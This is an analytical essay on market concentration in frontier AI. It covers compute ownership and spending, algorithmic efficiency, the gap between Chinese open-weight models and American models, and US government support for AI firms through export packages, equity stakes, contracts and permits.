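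Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Two of the three American labs at the frontier therefore got there without owning most of their chips. Owning chips has not been enough either. Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of them, yet Epoch AI judges that their internal labs are much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. The premise that only a few firms can reach the necessary scale is better supported for the companies that own the chips than for the labs that develop the models.

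Nvidia also depends on its largest customers. The top four or five brought in about half of its data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Nvidia's own disclosures, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates. This gives Nvidia good reason to help new buyers, and CoreWeave grew large partly because Nvidia invested in it and supplied it with chips.

### Spending on infrastructure

By July 2026, the largest technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and expected to add about $745 billion during the year (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). That $745 billion is more than 200 times the $3.3 billion the federal government budgeted for non-defence AI research in 2025, by Segal's count.

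Giant firms' earnings no longer cover the cost of research at this scale, although ITIF's case for such firms was that only they earn enough to pay for it. According to a CNBC report cited in Parekh (2026), *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI*, Amazon reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion in October because its capital spending had exceeded the cash from its operations, and it kept its spending plans for 2026 unchanged. A company in that position depends on lenders and investors. Amazon can borrow on better terms than a start-up, but this is a smaller advantage than being able to pay out of profits when nobody else can.

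Anthropic shows how far a newcomer can get with outside funding. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's estimate in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of the $10 billion goes to the hyperscalers, who use this rental income to justify buying more chips. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes the resulting loop, in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more infrastructure. A lab entering today would need far more money than Anthropic needed in 2023, and it would start with no customers and with much of the capacity already reserved.

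### How much compute a leading model takes

Given these sums, the internal measurements that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 are surprising. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, presented them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a reply to similar figures from OpenAI. He wrote that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

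The supercomputer data give an idea of what 10²⁶ operations cost. Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, had 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Training rarely gets close to peak speed. At 40% of it, Colossus would finish the job in

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 2 × 10²⁰) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. A cluster an eighth of the size, with 25,000 chips, would need just under four months. At the same price per chip it would cost $875 million, and if the chips last four years, the run would use up roughly $70 million of their value, before electricity and buildings. Dozens of companies could pay that.

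But they could not produce the model, because they would not know what to run. Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need vast amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data. A successful run follows many smaller ones, some of which fail. The $70 million is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but research evidently still costs far more than the final run.

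The 10²⁶ figure calls for some caution. As a commenter notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The disclosure also helps Anthropic's case to legislators, whom it has been asking since June to lower the legal threshold for frontier models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. On the other hand, Anthropic has an interest in looking hard to copy, so it has little to gain by announcing that its training runs use relatively little computing power.

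### Sixfold a year

Algorithms also play the larger role in outside estimates. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, the rate used in the earlier calculation about merging labs. This was difficult to estimate because early models fail a hard test completely and later ones get nearly everything right, so no single test works for long and scores from different years are not comparable.

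They solved this with item response theory, a method from the design of school examinations, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The method gives every model an ability *C* and every test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores under the rule

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With *a* = 1, a model one unit better should score 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, because those shared results put the tests on one scale.

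With abilities on a common scale, the researchers could look for models of equal ability from different years and compare how much compute each took to train. If a given ability cost 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year and 10²⁵ the next, efficiency has risen sixfold. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Together the two rates multiply effective compute by almost 25 a year, and on a logarithmic scale algorithms contribute

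ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4.1) ≈ 56%.

The sixfold estimate could be wrong in either direction. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to guess it. Anthropic says outsiders have guessed too high for its models, and if this is mainly true of recent ones, efficiency has grown faster than estimated. But if labs have increasingly trained their models on material that resembles the tests, part of the apparent gain reflects better test-taking rather than greater efficiency.

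Many ideas bring large gains only at scale, so the 56% doesn't show that ideas now matter more than scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in which mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of a model for each word, makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A university that could afford only the small run would find a gain of 10% and might well drop the idea.

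Compute also buys the ideas themselves. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI's own contribution explained 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once one allows for the extra chips that Anthropic gave its researchers. The argument uses a simple rule in which

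software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under this rule, quadrupling research compute with the same staff speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Five times the compute gives a factor of 2.1, very close to the result of the square-root rule borrowed from Gan's model in the earlier merger calculation. This gives some support to the case for large labs. The exponents are assumptions, but any plausible values imply that a lab with few chips will discover things more slowly, even if its discoveries take little compute to use.

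### Where the ideas came from

The record of invention is more mixed than either side in the antitrust debate suggests. The table lists some of the advances that led to today's language models.

| Advance | Year | Where | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deep neural network that won a major image-recognition contest | 2012 | University of Toronto | Mostly public research money |
| The transformer | 2017 | Google | Google |
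| Training from human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Donors to OpenAI, Google |
| Scaling laws for language models | 2020 | OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University | Investors including Microsoft |
| How to balance model size against data | 2022 | DeepMind | Google |
| A much faster way to compute attention, the transformer's central step | 2022 | Stanford University and University at Buffalo | Research grants and sponsors |
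| A commercial reasoning model | 2024 | OpenAI | Investors, above all Microsoft |
| A published recipe for reasoning models | 2025 | DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund |

Any such list depends on choices about what to include, and the newest entries are the least reliable because labs now keep many of their methods secret. Still, incumbents, start-ups and universities all appear on it. The Toronto team trained its network on two graphics cards made for video games. Kaplan was a physics professor when he led the 2020 study of scaling laws. DeepMind's work is hard to assign to one column because Google funded it after buying the independent start-up in 2014, but did not create the team.

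The start-ups' advances became more expensive over time, and incumbents increasingly financed them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donors and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. This supports ITIF's point that the giants' money mattered, but it is evidence only about money. OpenAI built the models, even though Microsoft had its own researchers and data centres.

Reasoning models are the most telling case because they account for much of the recent acceleration. A language model first learns to predict text, and then a second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137. The gain came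 from a different way of training, and OpenAI, whose 2024 revenue was about a hundredth of Google's, was the first to sell a model trained that way. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

Within about four months of the first release of OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek published a way to train a reasoning model, so the advance spread from an American lab to a rival with far fewer chips.

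### Hiring deals and mergers

Large companies have hired start-ups' researchers without buying the start-ups outright. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid the company about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. That August Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, who had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release his chatbot. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to run a new lab. The same year Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its leaders.

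Because the companies in these deals continued to exist, the deals were less likely than ordinary acquisitions to trigger a merger review, but each removed or weakened a possible challenger. Google lost Shazeer, a leading researcher, because it was slow to use his work, as critics of large firms would expect, but it then had the money to get him back, as defenders of large firms would expect. Researchers also leave the giants and the leading labs to found competitors, as former OpenAI employees, including Kaplan, did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. As long as investors will fund such startups, hiring deals need not leave all the talent in a few companies.

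Mergers have also tied labs to other businesses. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, used to be the only major independent lab that owned most of its compute. SpaceX took it over in February 2026 and later bought Cursor, a popular coding tool. By early December, SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build, according to DevOps.com. Neither deal raised the HHI among frontier labs, because SpaceX had no lab of its own and Cursor was mainly a customer of other labs. But Cursor used to let programmers choose among several companies' models, and its new owner has a reason to steer them towards its own model, Grok.

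Parekh notes that by October 2026 Anthropic was the merged company's biggest customer, so one frontier lab was renting compute it badly needed from the owner of another. Bedoya worried at the House hearing that a cloud provider might withhold compute from its own lab's competitors. That worry applies here too, though so far Musk's company has evidently preferred to rent out its compute.

### China's labs and the gap

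China's leading models come from several competing companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten important open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, released from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine come from five Chinese labs: DeepSeek, Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax. Of the five companies that Beijing designated as AI champions in 2018, only Alibaba is on the list. Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in several of the start-ups, an arrangement similar to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

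Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, he calculated the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Country | Lag when its weights came out |
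|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in this form on 4 November. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. People can therefore make the gap look smaller by measuring it just after a Chinese release, or larger by waiting a few weeks. Other methods produce similar estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites Epoch AI's figure of four months.

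Amazon owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, but its best open model trails that of Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, by about three months on Raschka's measure. This is evidence against the idea that scale decides the race, though Amazon may not have put its full effort into an open model.

The comparison leaves out closed Chinese models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, and Bloomberg reported that the company claims performance to rival Anthropic and OpenAI. If the claim is right, the gap is smaller than 93 days. Counting unreleased American models would widen the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.1 scores 174.6, while Anthropic's best public model scores 179.4 and its best internal model 186.3. If Kimi is level with Fable 5.1 on both indexes, it is about 5 points behind the public model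 and 12 behind the internal one. Moonshot presumably has unreleased models as well.

Benchmarks do not show whether a model is good enough to pay for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work despite the alarm it caused in January 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. By that standard, the Chinese labs have gained more ground than the gap in days suggests. Either way, a lead of three or four months is far short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for in its policy paper, and close to the worse scenario in that paper.

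### Rivalry or scarcity

One reason Chinese labs have kept up with a fraction of the compute may be that they compete hard with one another. In less than two years, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have each had the best Chinese open model at some point, which is the kind of turnover that Sakakibara and Porter found in Japan's successful export industries. If this is the main reason, merging American labs would give up the kind of competition that has helped Chinese labs.

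The other answer is that American chip controls forced Chinese labs to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient fine-tuning and other ways of saving compute after the controls of October 2022. It also finds that developers made more of their own copies, or "forks", of Chinese language-model software around major American policy announcements. Forks of Chinese projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 for American projects.

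These are correlations, as the study acknowledges. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and would have drawn Chinese developers to language models anyway. Beijing had also written support for open-source software into its five-year plan before the chip controls began. The evidence explains the direction of Chinese research better than its speed, because a shortage of chips gives a lab a reason to look for ways to use less computing power but doesn't let it run more experiments to find them.

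Tadepalli's rule implies that a Chinese lab with as many researchers as an American one but a fifth of the compute would progress at a little under half the American speed (0.2^0.45) and fall about six months further behind every year. Over the roughly 21 months between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, China would have fallen more than ten months further behind, but its lag at release halved from 130 days to 64.

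Neither rivalry nor thrift seems strong enough on its own to make up such a difference. Imitation is the most likely additional factor. A follower can read published papers, learn from a product's behaviour that something is possible, and, if Anthropic is right about distillation, train on the leader's answers. It avoids the failed experiments that the leader paid for. Imitation would also explain why the lag stays at a few months without disappearing, since nobody can copy a model before it exists.

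These explanations have different policy implications. If imitation matters most, a larger American lab would make discoveries sooner, but others would also copy them sooner, and better security would help preserve the American lead more than a merger would. If scarcity matters most, looser chip licences for China would reduce the pressure on its labs to economise but let them run more experiments, and would probably still help them overall. Rivalry is the only one of the three explanations that bears directly on whether to have national champions, and it is a reason not to have them.

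### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding would say that all these are measurements of the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the book behind his criticism of Anthropic, he argues that countries overtake others mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, and rarely by inventing it first or dominating the new industry that makes it. Spreading it depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

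Ding's cases are the industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of the science behind them, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding credits American machine tools and standardised parts, and the colleges that trained mechanical engineers to use them. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. Ding argues that it did not partly because American businesses and universities were better at putting computers to use. Each case has other explanations, such as America's size or Japan's property crash, and three or four cases cannot prove a theory of great powers, but they do show that a country can lead a glamorous industry without becoming the leading economic power.

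Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country needs common standards, technical training well beyond the top universities, low prices and a choice of suppliers. A few champions might not provide the last two. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American developers took up the major open models at similar rates just after release, but American use levelled off earlier while Chinese use kept growing. This is limited evidence of how the two countries compare, because programmers who download free models are a small part of an economy and the data leave out American companies that pay for closed models.

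Ding's theory may fit AI badly if AI speeds up its own development, because the most important adopter is then the lab that built it, which can start using it on the first day and has all the engineers it needs. Even after Tadepalli's correction, AI may explain a large part of Anthropic's acceleration. But if the leaders were pulling away, the public gap between American and Chinese models should have widened, and so far it has not. Until it does, adoption outside the labs could still take decades, as Ding's theory holds.

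## What support the US government gives AI firms

The US government favours American AI companies over foreign ones, but so far it has favoured dozens of them. It has given a good deal of selective support but has not tried to merge the labs. Little of the support is cash. Officials promote the companies' products abroad, speed up permits and licences, and buy AI for federal agencies. The government also became a part owner of the chip maker Intel.

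### How the export programme works

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. He directed the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages with everything a foreign buyer needs, from chips to finished applications. The stated purpose was to spread American technologies, standards and governance models, to strengthen alliances and "secure our continued technological dominance". The plan was for the State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other federal financing bodies to help Commerce close the deals, according to *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

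Commerce invited applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026, on terms set out in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies had to apply in groups that could supply all five layers of an AI system:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware
2. tools for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. cybersecurity
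5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

An American company had to lead each group, and no group could include a member from a "country of concern". Groups did not need to have a buyer.

Commerce also wanted at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from the United States. That could be difficult, because Taiwanese factories make most of the leading American-designed chips. If Taiwan added 60% of the value of a $1 billion hardware package, the American share could be at most $400 million, short of the required $510 million. Commerce could still approve such a package if it judged that the package served the national interest.

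Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program, three times as many as the Commerce Department had expected, Commerce official David Fogel told reporters (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). He called the technology contest with China "a race America has to win". Other officials worried that they had too few staff for so much commercial diplomacy.

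The department meant to check each application within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. On that schedule, an applicant who filed on the last day would have had an answer by about 19 September. Commerce announced the first 33 packages, 42% of the applications, eight weeks later, on 16 November. The other 45 may still succeed, since unsuccessful groups can revise their proposals and apply again.

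The Commerce Department was due to open a second route on 30 November, for groups that form around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This should suit smaller companies, which may have a good product for one layer but no partners for the other four.

### Two confusing names

*The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the administration would name "national champions", but Commerce's announcement reportedly did not use the term. The two lists may not be the same. Three days after the announcement, Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, still described the champions as yet to be named.

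The Commerce Department's call for proposals uses the term "National Champion Enterprise" for a foreign firm that supplies the main hardware or the models in an American export package for its own country. For example, a package for France could include a French lab's model if the Commerce secretary decided that this served American interests. The government is thus prepared to help other countries' champions when that makes an American package easier to sell.

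Federal agencies have also begun to write "super intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "AI". The export program is now called the American SI Exports Program, and the office that receives applications, formerly the National AI Center, is now the National SI Center, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) for the chips that train and run today's models. The new name does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence or is about to.

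### What designation is worth

Designated packages go on a "menu" that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. The packages' sellers can also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences, and referrals to federal lenders.

The U.S. Department of Commerce does not guarantee designated groups a licence, a loan or any particular lobbying effort, and it can still back a different package, or a company outside the programme, for the same contract. Its *AI Consortia* page says designated groups "receive priority access to federal financing", but under the call for proposals they only get priority in being referred to a lender, which then applies its usual standards.

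Faster licensing may be the most valuable benefit of designation, but unless the government hires more licensing officers, it means longer waits for American companies that aren't designated. Suppose officers have 100 applications waiting and can handle ten a week. If they take them in random order, the average wait is about five weeks. If 33 designated applicants go first, their average wait falls to under two weeks and everyone else's rises to almost seven.

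Whether the programme helps America as a whole depends on how many of the sales would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that industry would pursue without it. Commerce's terms partly address this by favouring markets where American help could sway a buyer who is also considering technology from a country of concern. But officials can designate a package for any market, and an applicant need not show that it would lose the sale without help.

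The government's usual measure of success does not show how many sales its help caused. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the department's advocacy with $383 billion of deals across all industries since January 2025, over five times the figure for the same period of the Biden administration. If nine tenths of those sales would have happened without official help, advocacy added about $38 billion. A better test for AI would compare designated packages with similar ones that just missed designation, or look at contracts for which a Chinese company made a serious bid.

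### Nineteen leaders, eleven packages for one of them

Nineteen companies lead the 33 packages, several of them leading more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. On Commerce's list, the chip designer AMD leads 11, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud unit and OpenAI lead one each. The remaining 14 companies lead the other 18.

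If each package counts equally, AMD has a third of the lead roles and the HHI is between about 1,390 and 1,500, depending on how those 14 companies divide their 18. Without AMD's packages it would be between about 620 and 870, so the list is widely spread except for AMD. Most people would call Nvidia America's champion in AI chips, and AMD is its challenger. Helping AMD abroad could therefore make the chip market less concentrated. If Nvidia had 80% of a foreign market and AMD 10%, moving five percentage points from Nvidia to AMD would cut the HHI by 650. This makes the programme a little like Europe's support for Airbus against Boeing, though nothing suggests that officials planned it that way. Commerce set no limit on the number of packages, and AMD may just have applied more often than other firms.

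The list also includes firms far smaller than the hyperscalers. Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that sells computing infrastructure, leads one package. Salesforce, which makes business software, leads another, built around its own and other companies' models.

The companies that lead the most packages may not earn the most money, however. Salesforce's package runs on its Hyperforce system, which runs on large public clouds such as Amazon's. A company may join any number of groups, so Nvidia could supply the chips for many packages that it does not lead. The packages may also differ greatly in value. If AMD's 11 packages brought in $200 million each and Nvidia's one brought in $10 billion, Nvidia would have more than four fifths of their combined sales. To find out whether the programme concentrates the industry, one would need to know the main supplier of each layer in each package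 and, later, the value of the contracts.

Some of the largest sales may not depend on the menu. In November 2026 the government agreed with Qatar to allow exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

Commerce's terms for the programme give members of a group no immunity from antitrust law, so rivals who used their meetings to fix prices could still face prosecution. Antitrust officials might hesitate to sue a group that the Commerce secretary had just declared to be in the national interest, though the Defense Department's backing did not save AT&T from a break-up.

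### The government as a shareholder

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already promised the company, mostly as grants for building chip factories. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In exchange for the shares, it also gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in the profits from them.

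The agreement also discourages Intel from separating its factories from its design business, a split that some investors had urged. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business, the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. Other shareholders would lose money if the market price were higher by then. The term therefore helps keep a large company whole without any antitrust decision.

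In June 2026 the discussion turned to government stakes in AI companies themselves. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, while Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about a government stake.

Public ownership has supporters in both parties. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, said of Intel that taxpayers should get shares for their money, and Senator Bernie Sanders agreed. For AI, the argument is that the public should share in the profits of a technology that may take some people's jobs. But a 5% stake in a lab worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. The lab's value would have to rise many times over for the stake to make much difference to ordinary households.

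The stake would also change the government's incentives, but it would only slightly weaken its incentive to bargain as a customer. The government already takes 21% of a profitable company's taxable income through corporation tax. A 5% stake adds a claim on 5% of the remaining 79 cents in each dollar, or roughly 4 cents. So if an agency overpaid a lab by a dollar, the government would eventually recover about 25 cents instead of 21.

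As a regulator, the government has more reason to be biased. Suppose a decision about electricity permits would move $10 billion of yearly profit from Anthropic to OpenAI. Tax revenue would be the same either way. But if the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain $395 million a year by deciding for OpenAI. That is trivial in the federal budget, but officials who had presented the stake as a good investment might care more about the investment's success than about the money.

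Equal stakes in every large lab would remove this bias, but the government would then profit from anything that raised the labs' combined earnings, including higher prices and fewer new competitors. Corporation tax already gives it a similar but weaker interest, because it also taxes the labs' customers, whose profits fall when AI becomes more expensive.

Safety rules could also be harder to pass. If a new rule cut the value of a $1 trillion lab by 10%, a 5% government stake would lose $5 billion. If the lab's shares were publicly traded, that loss could be visible overnight, but nobody would see the accidents the rule prevented. The government could reduce the problem by giving the shares to an independent fund with no role in regulation, or by holding them without votes and publishing every contact between the fund and the agencies.

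If the government takes a stake in an AI company, the rights attached to the stake deserve at least as much attention as its size. Ownership could give the government useful information about what a lab is doing, but it is an indirect way to gain control, since a 5% shareholder can easily lose a vote. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government got a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad, without taking a share of the profits. A similar right over an AI company could let officials block the sale of its models to a foreign buyer, but it could also let a president interfere with the company for political reasons.

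The government's deal with MP Materials, a rare earth producer, shows how many roles a government can take on at once. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares, guaranteed a minimum price for its main product for ten years, and arranged buyers for all the magnets from its new factory. Officials had a plausible reason, since China dominates the supply of these magnets. But the department would now find it very awkward to switch to a better American supplier. A government that owned part of an AI lab, bought its models and licensed its exports could end up in the same position, and the best supplier changes far more often in AI.

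### Defence contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts to develop AI for national security, each worth up to $200 million. The department may spend much less than that, and even the full amount would be small for a frontier lab. It would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's estimated spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

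The contracts are selective support because they favour four companies, but they did not make any of those companies large enough to train a frontier model. A contract can still help a lab win other customers. Learning to meet military security rules makes it easier to sell to other agencies, and banks or foreign governments may see the contract as a sign that the lab's products are safe to use. The department also kept several suppliers, so it has alternatives if it gets into a dispute with one, as it later did with Anthropic.

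Established technology companies have bigger defence contracts. In 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle signed a shared cloud computing agreement worth up to $9 billion. In 2025 the Army agreed to buy up to $10 billion of software and data services from Palantir over ten years. Spread over five and a half years, the full $9 billion for the four cloud companies would be about $1.6 billion a year, around 0.2% of what the largest technology companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

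Outside the military, AI firms have also helped the government by offering it steep discounts. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents. The companies presumably hoped to win users who would pay later. A small competitor can hardly match a price of $1, and an agency that has trained its staff on one product may be slow to change. These agreements might therefore do more to concentrate the federal market than the military's $200 million contracts.

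### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the administration's closest thing to a national AI project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Energy Department is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use those models for research in fields such as fusion, new materials and medicine. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

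In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements for its Genesis Mission with 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia, AMD and Armada. They remain competitors and do most of their work outside the project, so it bears little resemblance to a merger of the labs. The department also announced $320 million for early work that month. That is about 1% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion in the 1940s, equivalent to more than $30 billion today.

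The data may be worth more to AI companies than the money. The national laboratories have decades of results from experiments that no company could repeat, including some on nuclear weapons. An AI company that trained on those results could gain an advantage that its rivals could not buy. If any qualified American company can use the data on the same terms, the Genesis Mission is close to the horizontal policy that many economists prefer. But the project could unintentionally create a champion if one company gets the best data first or keeps the rights to a model trained on it.

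The department has also shared the cost of supercomputers. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD to build two at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The department provides the site and power, the companies provide the machines and capital, and both sides use the results. The project is large for science, but the hardware for the Colossus supercomputer alone cost about seven times as much.

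### Federal land and energy

Data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and the government controls some of each. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The companies are to pay for what they build.

That same month Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. A project qualifies automatically if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Any company may apply, but few can spend $500 million on a building and its equipment. The rule is therefore horizontal, but it mainly helps the largest firms. A lower threshold would help more firms, although agencies would have more projects to review and might take longer over each.

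Federal energy lending has indirectly helped particular companies. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation, a power company, $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The reactor's 835 megawatts would meet less than 2% of the new electricity demand that Anthropic expects from American AI by 2028.

The subsidy in a government loan is much smaller than the loan itself, because the borrower has to pay it back. If the government charges two percentage points less than a bank would, a $1 billion loan saves Constellation about $20 million a year. The same is true of the export financing that designated packages may receive. The $500 billion Stargate project, which Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, was to be a private investment by OpenAI and its partners, not government support, though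 the president's backing may have helped them get permits and attract investors.

The table lists the main measures. A large figure in the second column does not always mean a large benefit, for the reasons just given.

| Measure | Sum | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| Export packages | No fixed sum | 33 groups with 19 leaders |
| Intel shares | $8.9 billion | One company |
| Contracts with frontier labs, 2025 | Up to $200 million each | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
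| Military cloud agreement | Up to $9 billion | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Army software agreement | Up to $10 billion | Palantir |
| Genesis Mission, first awards | $320 million | Research projects, with 24 partner organisations |
| Oak Ridge supercomputers | $1 billion, public and private | AMD and its partners, federal scientists |
| Three Mile Island loan | $1 billion, repayable | Constellation, and Microsoft as the buyer |
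| Faster permits | No fixed sum | Builders of large data centres |

### A "Big AI State"

The administration justifies this support by saying that AI will determine economic growth and national security for decades, and that China's government already helps its companies. A foreign ministry choosing a national computing system may want assurances that only another government can give. Chinese state banks have long lent money to buyers of Chinese telecommunications equipment, and an American company cannot easily match a state's interest rates. These are good reasons for diplomacy and export credit, but weaker reasons for the government to own shares in a lab, because that would not make the lab's products cheaper for foreign buyers.

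The research institute Data & Society takes a more critical view, using the phrase "Big AI State" to describe the growing mutual dependence between the government and the large AI companies. The companies increasingly need federal permits, power and export licences, and the government increasingly needs their models and data centres for its own work, so each side has something to lose by restraining the other.

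This picture is less convincing if it means that the companies depend on public money, because most of the contracts are small compared with the companies' own spending. Intel is the clearest exception, and it was in trouble when the government stepped in.

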